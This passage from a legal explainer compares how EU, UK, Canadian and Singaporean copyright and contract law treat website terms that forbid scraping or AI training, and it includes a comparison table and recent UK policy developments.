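A ban on bots is harder to classify. The newspaper could describe it as an access rule that protects its servers, but the developer could argue that it indirectly bans analysis, because nobody can collect a million articles by hand. A limit on requests per minute would be easier for the newspaper to defend, since it protects the servers and still lets the developer collect the articles over time.

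Section 187 also protects only uses that the Act permits, and copying bare facts doesn't require permission under copyright law. Read literally, the section might void a ban on mining news articles but leave a ban on scraping flight times enforceable, the same kind of odd result as in *Ryanair*.

### The United Kingdom

British law has a much narrower exception. Under section 29A of the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, a person with lawful access to a work may copy it for computational analysis, but only for non-commercial research. A contract term that prevents this is unenforceable. A company training a commercial model in Britain generally needs a licence whatever the website's terms provide, so a ban on training usually forbids something that copyright law already restricts. The ban matters more for facts and other material that copyright doesn't protect.

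In December 2024 the government proposed an exception closer to the EU's, which would have allowed commercial mining unless rights holders had reserved their rights. Many musicians, authors and publishers objected that this would put the burden on them to opt out. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 then required ministers to report on the options. In its March 2026 report, the government said it no longer had a preferred option, and it left the 1988 Act's exception unchanged.

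### The same ban in four systems

The table covers the case where a website's owner holds the copyright in its articles and forbids AI training in the site's terms. The developer has lawful access to the articles and copies them in the country concerned.

| System | Does copyright law allow commercial training without a licence? | Can the website's terms forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | Probably, unless the rights holder has reserved mining | Yes, by a valid reservation or a contract, but not against research mining under Article 3 |
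| Canada | Unsettled, and dependent on fair dealing | Probably, if the developer accepted the terms |
| Singapore | Yes, under section 244 | No, although they can set conditions on access |
| United Kingdom | Generally not | Yes, but copyright law usually forbids it already |

EU law is less favourable to a platform that displays other people's posts. Under Article 4, the rights holder can reserve the right to mine a work, and a platform with a non-exclusive licence is not the rights holder for most of its pages. The platform could ask users to authorise a reservation on their behalf, much as Reddit relied on its user agreement to show that its users had authorised access controls. A user who wanted developers to train on her posts could refuse, at least in principle. The platform could still bring a contract claim against a scraper that had accepted its terms, and Judge Alsup's objection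 that the terms conflict with the US Copyright Act would not apply.

Developers can also choose where to train, which matters because each country's copyright law generally governs only copying within that country. Getty Images dropped its claim over the training of Stability AI's image generator during a 2025 trial in London because it lacked evidence that the training had taken place in Britain. A contract, however, can restrict training abroad. A company that promises a British website not to train on the site's photographs breaks that promise by training on them in Virginia, although the website may then have to persuade an American court that copyright law does not preempt its contract claim.
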